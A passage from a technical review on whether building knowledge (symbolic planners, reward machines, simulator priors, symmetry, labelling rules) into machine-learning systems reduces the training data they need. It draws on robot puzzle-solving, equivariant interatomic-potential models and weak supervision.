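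With four blocks, the order of moves matters more. If unreliable movement were its only problem, π0 would have solved about one puzzle in eight, but on average it completed only 2.5% of the steps. It carried the first block towards the right-hand platform, as in the three-block puzzle, instead of the middle one. The version with the correct plan made the same mistake, even though its command named the middle platform. That version got the block to the middle only when it happened to drop it there on the way past.

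The systems differed in more than the planner. The planner-based system had a separate object detector, and its controllers received the relative positions of the relevant blocks, while π0 had to infer everything from the pixels. Training a detector requires images in which the objects' positions are known. A simulator provides these positions automatically, but in a real workshop someone would have to mark or measure them. The planner-based system also received a list of feasible transitions between arrangements. The experiment is good evidence that this combination needs few demonstrations, but it can't show how much the symbolic rules contributed. To find out, one could replace only the planner with a network that learns the order of moves from examples.

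The fine-tuning may also have put π0 at a disadvantage, because the official script applied a conversion meant for a different format of movement data. Duggan and colleagues kept the conversion for consistency and report that switching it off did not change the overall pattern.

A general-purpose model can also supply the plan. Duggan and colleagues showed three such models pictures of the start and goal and explained the rules in words. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, gave an optimal plan in 84% of 50 attempts. The other two, both small open models, never gave a valid one. In this experiment, the hard part for π0 was carrying out the plan.

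### Newer robot models

In *Vector-Quantized World Model*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several later models, including π0.5, the successor to π0, on a physical four-disc Hanoi puzzle. These models still succeeded only when their training data contained the solution. Xu and colleagues' own system, which learned from short recordings of a robot moving discs, completed the whole task every time and beat the industrial models by at least 95 percentage points.

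This system has no operators or stated rules. It first learns a controller that can reach nearby scenes and a predictor of how the scene changes when the controller acts. It then picks a small set of recorded scenes so that the controller can reach at least one of them from anywhere in the recordings. Finally, it learns which of these scenes can follow which and searches for the shortest route to the goal. Planning about five minutes of movement takes less than a second.

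The result weakens the case for explicit rules, because here search alone combined short movements into a long solution. But all the intermediate targets come from the recordings, so the system can find new sequences only through arrangements like those it has seen. An operator with variables, by contrast, also applies to a fifth disc that appears in no recording.

Robot models do well on more ordinary tasks without a planner. *S²-VLA* (2026) reports 96.4% success on the long tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household jobs. This result is consistent with the failures on the Hanoi puzzle, because the standard LIBERO test uses tasks that also appear in the training demonstrations.

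Studies that add task structure to a robot model and compare it with the same or a similar model alone are more informative than comparisons of unrelated systems. Their gains are usually smaller:

- Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NS-VLA*, split each instruction into a symbolic plan and tracked the current step. With few demonstrations, success rose from 71.2% to 76.5% on LIBERO, from 45.4% to 51.8% on a harder variant that the model hadn't trained on, and from 40% to 60% on a real robot. Their system also learned from its own successful attempts, so the plan may not account for all of this.
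- *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lets a planning agent call a robot model for one step at a time and check the result. In 60 real-robot trials, average success was 58.3%, compared with 16.7% for a fine-tuned π0.5 alone. On two simulated benchmarks, the gains were only about four and six points.
- *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives π0.5 a written memory. When sorting a series of packages, its average success per stage rose from 31.3% to 46.9%, but it placed all four packages in only 12.5% of runs.

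These gains are all much smaller than the 78-point gain on the four-block puzzle, where one fixed rule determines every legal move. Like the Hanoi comparison, these studies don't report a reduction in training data.

### Reward machines

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, so its training data are its interactions with the environment. Someone has to program the reward, but the learner usually receives only the resulting numbers. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner use the structure of the reward program as well.

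A reward machine is a small set of states, with a table that shows how events move the task from one state to another and what reward each transition earns. In one example, a simulated agent has to deliver coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Reaches the office | No coffee | 0 |
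| Has coffee | Reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| Either | Steps on a decoration | Finished | 0 |

If the agent enters the office before it has found coffee, it earns no reward, and an ordinary learner learns only that this step does not lead to coffee. According to the table, however, the same step would have earned a reward of 1 if the agent had been carrying coffee, so the program stores both the real experience and the hypothetical one. Each interaction yields one experience for every state of the machine. By the time the agent finds the coffee, it may already have learned the way to the office.

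The test of this method is well controlled because the ordinary learner also knew which state the machine was in, so the two learners differed only in whether they used the table to generate extra experiences. The extra experiences helped in every test, especially when rewards were rare. In one task, a simulated running robot with six joints had to go back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. With the extra experiences, it learned to complete nine laps on average. The ordinary learner was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation. Because it never reached a useful level, the upper limit on the data saved in reaching that level was not measured.

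Some of the benefit may come from extra computation. In the neural network tests, the program trained on a larger batch of experiences after each interaction, in proportion to the number of machine states. An ordinary learner that replayed more old experiences at each step would have been a useful additional baseline.

The method also depends on the agent sometimes making progress on one part of a task while attempting another. In a second running task, the robot had to pass four markers in order and earned the main reward only at a fifth. Early movements would earn almost nothing in any machine state, so the extra experiences helped only slightly and inconsistently.

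A person has to supply both the reward machine and a detector for its events. A basic reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep an unlimited count. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters and adapts the method of generating hypothetical experiences to work with them. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) infers the machine from recorded behaviour, which saves the designer the time of writing it by hand but uses data to find structure that a person could have provided.

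### A simulator as a prior for driving

Control also requires predicting how a machine will respond to each command. A simulator can provide rough predictions, and *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, by Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), uses them as a prior, a statement of which predictions are plausible before any data arrive.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a prior works. Suppose a simulator predicts that a car will travel at 1.0 metres per second after a certain command, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and each measurement of the speed has an uncertainty of 0.2. Bayes' rule weights each source by one over the square of its uncertainty, so the simulator's prediction counts as much as four measurements. If the measurements average 1.3, the combined estimate is 1.06 after one measurement, 1.24 after 16 and 1.29 after 100. The estimate starts close to the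 simulator's prediction and approaches the measured average as data accumulate.

Treven and colleagues apply this idea to whole functions. Their program runs the simulator many times with different plausible settings, such as masses and lengths, and adds a random smooth curve to each result to allow for effects the simulator leaves out. The results show which predictions are plausible. The program then trains several networks to fit the real data while staying close to plausible predictions where data are scarce. How much the networks' predictions differ indicates how uncertain the prediction is.

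One test of the method used a radio-controlled car that had to turn through 180 degrees and park about two metres away. This manoeuvre makes the car drift, which the simulator could not represent because it ignored tyre slip. After each attempt, the program updated its predictions and practised in its learned model before driving again. With the simulator as its prior, it needed about half as many attempts as the same learning method with a general-purpose prior. The car drove close to the target on the first attempt and parked almost perfectly by the tenth, while without the simulator it was still driving away from the target.

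The amounts of data are small. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference* (Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), used 20 attempts of 100 steps each on the same task. At 30 commands a second, that is about 67 seconds of driving, and ten attempts amount to 33 seconds. Saving half of that matters mainly because a person may have to reset the car after each attempt.

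In another test, the program learned from driving data that people had collected beforehand. A version with a more detailed simulator, which included the tyres, matched the method without a simulator using a fifth of the data. The saving therefore depends on the quality of the simulator. It also depends on the amount of data, because the methods performed similarly in Rothfuss and colleagues' tests of prediction accuracy once they had plenty of examples.

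These comparisons isolate the effect of the prior better than those with π0, because the learning method stays the same and only the prior changes. They show that an incomplete model can reduce the number of real trials needed if the learner can depart from it. Adjusting only the simulator's settings to fit the data worked less well, because no setting could produce drift.

### Missing operators, wrong symbols and tasks without clean steps

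A planner can use only the actions it has operators for. If a job requires a screwdriver and no operator describes screwing, the planner either finds no plan or finds one that won't work. Lorang and colleagues expect that adding a few arrangements and pictures to the graph will usually fix this, but the operators are harder to infer for larger tasks. Their solver took almost no time on a task with two nuts and two pegs, but about a day on a simulated kitchen.

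Language models may take over some of this work. In *Learning HTNs from Visual Demonstration with Vision-Language Models*, La, Mahadevan and colleagues gave such models videos and a set of basic operators and asked them to work out higher-level strategies. The results were much better for stacking blocks, which has four basic actions, than for a cooking game in which two players must coordinate.

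Plans also depend on a correct reading of the scene. If a detector reports the smallest block on the wrong platform, the planner solves the wrong problem. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model describes the starting state and a planner then searches with PDDL rules. Fairly small models used this way outperformed larger ones that chose actions directly. But the rules only exclude actions that are impossible in the state as described, so they don't protect against a wrong description. Images can also be misleading about progress, since a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the right object is inside. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains rewards that take earlier steps into account. The system still succeeded in only 31.8% of attempts on 18 long tasks, although this was 9.2 points better than the strongest alternative.

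Symbolic descriptions can omit physical details that matter. Lorang and colleagues' controller receives data only on the objects whose symbolic state changes, so it has no information about a neighbouring tower that the arm might knock over. They acknowledge that learning can fail if the operators are too coarse to give the controller the information it needs.

Finally, some tasks, such as kneading dough, have no natural points where one step ends and the next begins, and dividing them can make the result worse. Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested a version of their method that learns a separate skill for each transition in the reward machine. This version often learned fastest at first, and it performed best on the run past the markers, where the robot only had to keep going. On the back-and-forth run, it completed about six laps, compared with nine for the undivided method. Each skill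 aimed to reach its own end point as quickly as possible, so the robot arrived at full speed and overshot the turn, while the undivided method learned to slow down first.

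## Measurements of symmetry, from small datasets to large ones

The systems in the robot comparisons differed in several ways at once, and there is no obvious way to measure how much knowledge a planner contains. Symmetry is easier to quantify because the transformations in a finite symmetry group can be counted. According to the theorems about invariant kernel methods, a group of |G| transformations can cut the number of examples needed by a factor of up to |G|. An experimenter can vary the size of the group and check whether the reduction grows with it.

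### A rotation group of adjustable size

Adly ran this experiment on a ring divided into petals and gaps. Each input is a point in the ring, labeled by whether it lies in a petal. With n evenly spaced petals, turning the ring by 1/n of a full turn moves each petal onto the next, so n rotations (counting the full turn) leave every label unchanged. Adly used rings with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 petals and added 5% random noise to the labels.

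The ordinary network in this test has 1,185 adjustable numbers. The symmetric network has the same design, but it processes all n rotated copies of a point and averages the outputs. For each ring, Adly looked for the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy, doubling the size from 50 examples up to 6,400. With 12 petals, the symmetric network needed 400 examples and the ordinary one 6,400, a 16-fold saving where the theory predicts 12-fold. Because the sizes doubled at each step, the closest savings the test could measure were 8-fold and 16-fold.

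Narrower petals make the task harder for both networks. To cancel this effect, Adly plotted log₂(N_ordinary / N_symmetric) against log₂(n), where N is the number of examples each network needs and n is the number of petals. A slope of 1 means that doubling the number of petals doubles the ratio of N_ordinary to N_symmetric. The measured slope was 1.28, so each doubling multiplied the ratio by about 2.4. Adly had planned to use the slope for the symmetric network alone, but switched to this measure after seeing in the data that the planned one depended on the difficulty of the task.

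The estimated slope changes with the random seeds and the accuracy target. A 95% interval of 0.92 to 2.05 accounts only for the choice of ring sizes, not for variation in the example counts between runs. In a replication with five new random seeds, the symmetric network needed 1,600 examples for 12 petals, four times as many as before. The interval from that replication, which also accounts for differences between seeds, runs from −0.63 to 1.72. It includes zero, the slope at which a larger group saves no more data than a small one. The slope also fell from about 0.96 at an accuracy target of 70% to 0.14 at 85%.

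Adly then repeated part of the test with smaller steps between dataset sizes and got a slope of −0.82, with an interval from −4.82 to 1.71. This result is inconclusive, partly because the largest training set had 1,600 examples, too few for the ordinary network to reach the target with eight petals. The experiment therefore shows one large saving of about the predicted size, but it doesn't establish how the saving grows with the size of the group.

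### A wrong group of the same size

Averaging over rotated copies restricts a network whatever the angle of rotation, and perhaps any equally strong restriction would help. Adly tested this with a control that averages the same number of copies but rotates them by 0.7 times the correct angle. With four petals, the control rotates in steps of 63 degrees instead of 90. Starting from the centre of a petal, the first two steps land in gaps and the third lands in a petal, so the average mixes points that have different labels.

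The right rotations clearly beat the wrong ones, with an interval from 0.79 to 3.26 for the difference in slope between the two groups. Compared with the ordinary network, which has no built-in symmetry, the wrong group had a slope of −0.77, which means that its disadvantage grew with the number of petals. The interval for this comparison is −1.93 to 1.48, so the harm is likely but not established. Adly considers this harm the study's most reliable finding, but supports it with the first interval, which compares the wrong group with the right one rather than with the ordinary network.

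Another control penalised large weights, which restricts the network without using any symmetry. Its slope was −0.04, so a general restriction did not produce the saving.

Adly also replaced up to 30% of the training labels with labels from a lopsided pattern. The slope for the right group stayed between 1.12 and 1.24. The ring itself was still perfectly symmetric, so this experiment did not test what happens when a symmetry is only approximately true.

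### Augmentation in place of built-in symmetry

Data augmentation can supply the same symmetry without changing the network. In Adly's version, an ordinary network processes all n copies of each training point, and the loss depends on the average of its outputs. At test time it processes only one copy. With three or more petals, this network never reached 80% accuracy in the first run, even with 6,400 examples. When Adly also averaged the outputs at test time, the network matched the symmetric one exactly, epoch by epoch, in all 245 comparisons, because the two procedures were then the same calculation.

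The failure without averaging is weak evidence about ordinary augmentation, which compares the output for each rotated copy with the label separately. Adly's loss required only the average to be right, so training did not push the output for each copy to be accurate. The exact match also would not occur in a network that builds the symmetry into every layer, because averaging the final outputs doesn't make the intermediate layers equivariant.

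Both procedures take n times as much computation per example. If they need only 1/n as many examples, the total computation for training stays about the same, so the symmetry reduces the number of labels needed but not the computing time.

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested ordinary augmentation on a much larger problem, the motion of solid objects that fall and collide. Each simulated scene contained 3 to 10 objects with surfaces made of triangles. The network received the scene at two successive moments and predicted the positions of every triangle's corners at the next moment. If the whole scene is rotated, including the direction of gravity, the correct prediction rotates with it. The study compared an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, with a transformer that had equivariant layers.

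Brehmer and colleagues kept the training computation fixed and varied the number of distinct examples by a factor of 100,000. On small datasets, the ordinary transformer fell far behind. Augmentation, which applied new random transformations to each scene on every pass, closed the gap once training made thousands of passes through the data. It made no difference when each example appeared only once.

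The equivariant transformer remained more accurate even with practically unlimited data. At every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, its error was about half that of the ordinary transformer. According to the fitted curves, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. However, two models with the same nominal operation count could differ by a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant transformer's many small operations used the hardware poorly. Much of its advantage could therefore disappear in practice unless programmers optimise the equivariant design as thoroughly as the ordinary one.

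### Scaling exponents on 34 million molecules

In Brehmer and colleagues' tests, the ratio between the errors of the models with and without built-in symmetry stayed roughly constant as computation increased. If a model's error is proportional to D^(−β), where D is the amount of data, halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. The advantage of built-in symmetry would grow with scale if it increased β, as the kernel theorems predict for continuous symmetries.

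Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, measured such exponents for interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. Chemists use these predictions to simulate how the atoms move. The training labels come from computationally intensive quantum-mechanical calculations. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it.

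The training set contained 34 million molecules, and each network processed every molecule once. All four networks use message passing, in which each atom repeatedly collects information from its neighbours. One has no built-in rotational symmetry. Of the other three, EGNN attaches ordinary vectors to the atoms, GemNet-OC works with distances and angles among up to four atoms, and eSEN uses more detailed descriptions of direction. The table shows the factor by which data or computation must grow to halve the error, calculated from the exponents. The data columns apply when the amount of data limits accuracy.

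| Network | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Computation exponent | Computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotations | 0.31 | 9.4 times | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 5.9 times | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 4.0 times | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

eSEN's data saving over the first network grows by a factor of about 3.7 each time the error is halved. The gap in accuracy also widens with more computation. The fitted errors are 0.93 without built-in rotations and 0.70 for eSEN at 10¹⁵ operations, and 0.48 and 0.11 at 10¹⁷. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ordering when they measured training time in hours on identical hardware, so slow equivariant operations did not cancel the advantage.

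Symmetry alone can't explain these numbers. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotational symmetry exactly, yet their exponents range from 0.39 to 0.75. They differ in how much geometric detail they can represent. eSEN's computation exponent also improved when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let it represent direction more finely while keeping the same symmetry.

The kernel theorems also predict a much smaller effect. The molecules have 27 atoms on average, or 81 coordinates, and rotations account for only three of them. Removing three dimensions out of 81 should raise the exponent by about 4% at most, but the measured exponent more than doubled. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry may do more than reduce the number of dimensions, and call for a theory that explains it. The equivariant networks may also suit molecules better for reasons other than symmetry.

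#### Attempts to teach the symmetry

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to give the first network the symmetry through training. They added a penalty based on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule, which made each training step require about six times as much computation. The data exponent rose slightly, but the exponent for computation did not change. They tested only this form of penalty.

Another test used only 1% of the molecules, about 340,000, and made 100 passes through them. Without augmentation, the first network eventually overfitted. With random rotations, its error fell along the same curve as with fresh molecules, but the gap to eSEN continued to widen. Augmentation therefore replaced new data here, but not the equivariant design. On rigid bodies, it had replaced both when data were scarce, perhaps because the two transformers there were otherwise more alike.

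### Large models that learn rotations from data

Results from 2026 make it harder to treat these exponents as a general law. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which has no built-in rotational symmetry and learns it through data augmentation. Their largest model has 730 million parameters and was trained on three materials datasets.

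On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark that includes predicting which crystals are stable, PET's F1 score was 0.924, compared with 0.925 for eSEN, the design with the best exponents in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study. On a measure of error in predicted vibrations, where lower is better, PET scored 0.119, compared with 0.125 for the best constrained model in the comparison and 0.170 for eSEN. PET's scores come from averaging its predictions over a set of rotations, but the averaging made a noticeable difference only to a measure of crystal shape.

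On a standard molecular dataset, a smaller PET model with 190 million parameters had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven parts of the test set and lower force errors on five. Bigi and colleagues trained it for three times as many epochs as the published eSEN model, but each epoch took less time, and they estimate that training the two models required about the same computation.

#### Which symmetries a network can learn

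Rotations and reflections are the only symmetries not built into PET. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies augmentation would need for each symmetry, assuming that the energy can change substantially when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström. An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere of about 200 square ångströms. Dividing that area into patches 0.1 ångström wide gives about 20,000 orientations. A large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so a network can learn rotational symmetry from it.

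A program can list 30 neighbouring atoms in 30!, or about 3 × 10³², different orders, far too many to learn from examples. There are even more possible shifts, because a molecule can be anywhere. PET therefore has both symmetries built in, as do nearly all modern interatomic potentials. Reflection, by contrast, requires only one extra copy of each training example. By this reasoning, the symmetries most worth building in are those with the most transformations to learn, and rotations are a borderline case.

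#### Quantities beyond energy

Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, applied PET to quantities that vary with direction in more complicated ways than energy does. An exactly equivariant network needs steeply more computation as it keeps more detail about direction, so designers usually limit that detail. To show the risk of limiting it, Abbott and colleagues fitted networks to electronic properties of a single arrangement of 64 gold atoms and tested them on 99 others. When an equivariant network called MACE kept too little detail, it often did no better on the finest patterns than a model that always predicts zero. MACE worked well when it kept enough detail. Nearly every PET model of matching size also worked well, and took less computation to run.

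Trained on 1.66 million molecular structures, a small PET model ran faster than the published version of MACE for the same task and predicted more accurately how charge is distributed and how it responds to an electric field. The speed comparison somewhat favors PET, because PET used single-precision arithmetic while MACE used double, and Abbott and colleagues did not turn on the fastest available software for MACE. For nuclear magnetic resonance, a single PET model matched or beat a group of eight earlier models, but these were also versions of PET, so the result isn't evidence against building rotational symmetry into a model.

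The comparison on electron density was closer. When PET was trained on the same target as NequIP, an equivariant network, it reached similar accuracy only after further training with a better-suited loss, and NequIP still did better on unfamiliar molecules. PET became more accurate than NequIP when Abbott and colleagues changed how they computed the target, but no version of NequIP has been trained on the new target. PET could process 14 times as many atoms at once as NequIP on the same graphics card.

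Abbott and colleagues trained PET to predict the electron density of pairs of molecular fragments and compared it with an older kernel method that has the symmetry built in. The kernel method was trained on 2,000 pairs. PET did better after training on about 300 pairs from scratch, or on 100 after pretraining on other molecules, plus 100 pairs for validation in each case. A flexible network without the symmetry can therefore need fewer examples than a less capable method with it, although pretraining requires additional data.

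### The bitter lesson

The dispute over molecular models is part of an older one. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that building in knowledge helps researchers in the short term, but computing power keeps getting cheaper, and general methods overtake when much more of it becomes available. Sutton explicitly includes symmetries among the things designers should not build in, and says they should build in only methods that can discover such structure.

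In *The Importance of Being Scalable*, Qu and Krishnapriyan (2024) noticed that raising the level of directional detail in an equivariant network for interatomic potentials also adds parameters, which earlier comparisons had ignored. They enlarged the less detailed versions until all had about the same number of parameters. On two million examples of catalyst simulations, many were then about as accurate as the most detailed version. Their own network, EScAIP, ran at least ten times as fast as existing models and used a fifth of the memory. When a molecule was rotated, EScAIP's predicted forces rotated with it almost perfectly, with a similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 is exact.

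The argument is especially strong in this field because the labels come from computation. As computing gets cheaper, chemists can train larger networks and run more quantum-mechanical calculations to produce training data. A faster network also lets them simulate more atoms for longer, which is usually the purpose of the model. The argument is much weaker where labels come from patients or physical experiments, because cheaper computing does not produce more of them.

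Defenders of built-in knowledge have a strong reply to Sutton: symmetries and conservation laws are facts about the physical world, not rough human guesses. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Bittersweet Lesson* and related responses that make this argument. More data can show that a guess is wrong, but no data will show that the energy of an isolated molecule depends on its orientation. A network that has to learn that orientation doesn't matter uses examples and parameters on something its designers already knew.

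Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's exponents challenge Sutton most directly, because they suggest that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with computation, whereas he predicts that it will fade. Small equivariant models also remain competitive. Creed and colleagues mention Nequix, which rivals much larger models on Matbench Discovery with about 700,000 parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as in the largest PET model.

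Even the networks supposedly built on Sutton's advice contain a good deal of physics. PET builds in the symmetries of order and position. EScAIP receives distances and summaries of bond directions that do not change when the molecule rotates, so most of the rotational symmetry is already in its inputs. Designers therefore have to choose which symmetries to enforce and which to leave to training. Creed and colleagues consider it an open question whether built-in physical knowledge still helps at extreme scale.

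### Why the studies disagree

The unconstrained networks differ in design. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that their network without built-in rotations got worse with more layers, while the equivariant ones improved up to about 12 to 16 layers, and they left out plain transformers because training was unstable. PET avoids that weakness with a different kind of transformer, in which the links between an atom and its neighbours exchange information. The exponent of 0.31 comes from one unconstrained design, and a better one might have a higher exponent.

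The studies also differ in training schedule. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's main experiment used each molecule once, in a single orientation. PET was trained with many passes through its data, with random rotations, and the ordinary transformer in the rigid-body study also needed many passes before augmentation closed the gap. A single pass favours built-in symmetry because augmentation can't present the same molecule in different orientations. But the gap to eSEN also widened in the 100-pass test, so the schedule doesn't account for all of it.

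The studies also hold different quantities fixed. Adly counted the examples needed to reach a fixed accuracy, the only one of these measures that directly gives a data saving. Brehmer and colleagues fixed the nominal computation. Bigi and colleagues and Abbott and colleagues mostly compared finished models on accuracy, speed and memory, and an unconstrained model can do better in such a comparison even if it needed more examples or more training passes. Their results are good evidence that large datasets can make built-in rotational symmetry unnecessary for accuracy, but much weaker evidence about how many labels the symmetry would have saved.

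The choice of training examples can matter more than symmetry or dataset size. Creed and colleagues describe models trained on 400,000 carefully chosen structures that matched or beat models trained on a dataset 250 times as large. The two sets of models did not differ in symmetry, so symmetry does not explain the result.

A more decisive test would train PET with and without exact rotational symmetry on the same materials, at many dataset sizes, with augmentation and until both versions stop improving. Comparing the two learning curves would separate the effect of the symmetry from that of the architecture.

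### Accuracy without exact symmetry

A model can be accurate on average and still break a symmetry badly enough to change a result. In one crystal form of titanium, which is unstable at low temperature, the symmetry of the arrangement makes the forces on each atom cancel. If a search for a low-energy arrangement starts from this form and uses an equivariant model, it stays there. With PET, small errors in the symmetry pushed the crystal into a different, more stable form. This may suit a chemist looking for stable materials, but it is a mistake if the aim is to study the original form.

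Bigi and colleagues then let PET adjust the atoms in 256,963 crystals and checked whether each kept its original symmetry. At a strict tolerance of 0.01 ångström, 70% did. This rose to 88% at 0.1 ångström, so many of the departures were tiny. A version that predicts forces directly, instead of calculating them from the energy, kept the symmetry of only 16% at the strict tolerance. Averaging over rotations and reflections raised this to 77%.

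In Abbott and colleagues' tests, PET's predicted light-scattering spectra matched the reference almost perfectly on average, but for one molecule the match ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on the molecule's orientation. Averaging over orientations did not make that spectrum more accurate. The likely cause was too little similar chemistry in the training data, so dependence on orientation can be a sign that a prediction is unreliable. For the most accurate electron-density models, the variation with orientation in one derived quantity was about half the total error, so imperfect symmetry may become the main limit on accuracy as other errors shrink.

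#### What a low test error can hide

Exact symmetry does not guarantee a correct simulation either. A molecular simulation should visit each arrangement of atoms with a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the arrangement's energy and kT is a measure of thermal energy that rises with temperature. Ananth and Yue (2026) prove in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* that a model can have extremely small average errors in energy and force yet visit almost entirely the wrong arrangements.

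Suppose a system of 100 atoms should spend a fraction e^(−300), or about one part in 10¹³⁰, of its time in some region. No test set will contain an arrangement from that region. If the model's energy there is too low by 3kT per atom, or 300kT in total, the region's weight grows by a factor of e^300, and the simulation will spend half its time there. With an error of 4kT per atom, it would spend almost all its time there, and the test error would still be practically zero.

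Ananth and Yue also prove that a simulation can get stuck near its starting point for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms. This can happen even if the model reproduces every training energy and force exactly and the simulation starts from a training example.

Ananth and Yue's main theorems concern smooth energy functions with no built-in symmetry. But under some further assumptions, they also construct a model that respects rotations, reflections and the interchange of identical atoms, and it still settles into the wrong arrangements. A lower limit on the predicted energy, which is a different kind of knowledge from symmetry, would prevent this error by keeping the prediction from falling far below the true energy anywhere. Some recent potentials include a partial version of this limit, a force that pushes atoms apart when they get too close, but the false low-energy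 regions in the proofs need not involve atoms that are close together. Ananth and Yue prove only that models with this error exist, and it is unknown how often ordinary training produces one.

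## Reviews, deployed systems and the cost of supplying knowledge

In experiments, researchers usually count the examples a system trains on but not the work of supplying its knowledge. A systematic review, which searches the literature by a fixed procedure, can show how often researchers measure a reduction in training data and what they count when they do.

### What systematic reviews find

Engineers in prognostics and health management try to detect faults in machines and predict how long parts will last. Serious failures are rare, so there are few labelled examples of them, and many researchers add physical knowledge to compensate. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) reviewed this work in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*. They searched two literature databases and a preprint server, ending in May 2025, and found nearly 5,000 usable records. A program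 ranked these by likely relevance, and two reviewers screened 1,528 of them and kept 384. Filtering by the standing of the journal or conference left 212, and reading those in full left 129.

The studies consistently reported better predictions than conventional baselines. But Braun and colleagues found that researchers rarely tested data efficiency with a dedicated protocol, such as training the same models on datasets of several sizes. Many also didn't count simulated data or the measurements used for calibration when reporting how much data their models needed. A model trained on 50 real batteries and 5,000 simulated ones, using a simulator calibrated with measurements from another 20, has learned from more than 50 examples. Most studies concern lithium-ion batteries and bearings, and most solutions are specific to one problem. The review's screening may have missed about one relevant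 paper in twenty.

Reviews of language processing have similar findings. In *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) started with 21,462 search results from three years, kept the 1,902 from highly ranked publishers, and selected 59 studies after two rounds of reading. In 15 of the 59, the researchers reported that their system needed less training data. Many of the other 44 may never have tested this, so the 44 can't be counted as negative results.

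Hamilton and colleagues recorded these benefits as each study reported them. They could not pool the results because nearly every study used its own dataset. One system that answers questions about pictures matched its baselines with 10% of the training images, but the pictures were synthetic and its designers had to write a special language for the questions. All 59 studies reported results level with or above their benchmarks, which is unlikely for a whole field unless failures go unpublished.

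Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, found 172 papers by searching for keywords in leading language and vision venues from 2017 to 2024, then removed short papers and those that did not combine networks with symbolic reasoning. They set aside synthetic tests designed to suit a new method. In seven comparisons on more realistic benchmarks, the neurosymbolic system scored lower in five, by 3.7 to 20 points. One of its two wins used an easier measure, which counted an answer as correct if it was among the system's top two.

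These comparisons are between unrelated systems, so they don't measure a data saving, but two cases are relevant. The 20-point gap was in fact-checking, where the neurosymbolic system had learned from a small labelled set, while the other system had used no labelled data and learned from unlabelled text and another model. In the second case, a network with logical rules was effective at finding the structure of conversations when labels were scarce, but a simpler network without the rules overtook it as the number of labels grew.

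### How labelling rules work

Knowledge can also supply the labels. A labelling rule is a small program that either labels an example or abstains. In a system for finding complaints about late deliveries, one rule might label any message containing "still waiting" as a complaint, and another might label any message from a newsletter address as not a complaint. Both rules will sometimes be wrong, and researchers call training on such labels weak supervision.

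A program can estimate how accurate the rules are without knowing any correct answers. Suppose three rules vote yes or no on every message and make their errors independently. If rule i is right with probability aᵢ, two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong. Writing eᵢ for 2aᵢ − 1, this gives

2 × (agreement rate of rules i and j) − 1 = eᵢeⱼ

In an invented example, rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of messages, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.64, so e₁ is 0.8 and rule 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for rule 2 and 70% for rule 3. It requires assuming that the rules are better than chance, because rules that were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree with each other just as often.

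The program then weights the votes. If rule 1 votes yes and the other two vote no, rule 1's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for yes, while the others give odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 3 for no. When both answers are equally common, the combined probability of yes is 49%, whereas a simple majority would give a definite no. A classifier trained on these probabilities, called soft labels, can pick up on words that none of the rules mention.

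The estimates can be badly wrong when the rules are not independent. Suppose rule 3 is a copy of rule 2, and both are right 80% of the time. Because they always agree, the same calculation puts their accuracy at 100% and lowers the estimate for rule 1 from 90% to 74%. More unlabelled messages would not correct these errors.

### Google's Snorkel DryBell

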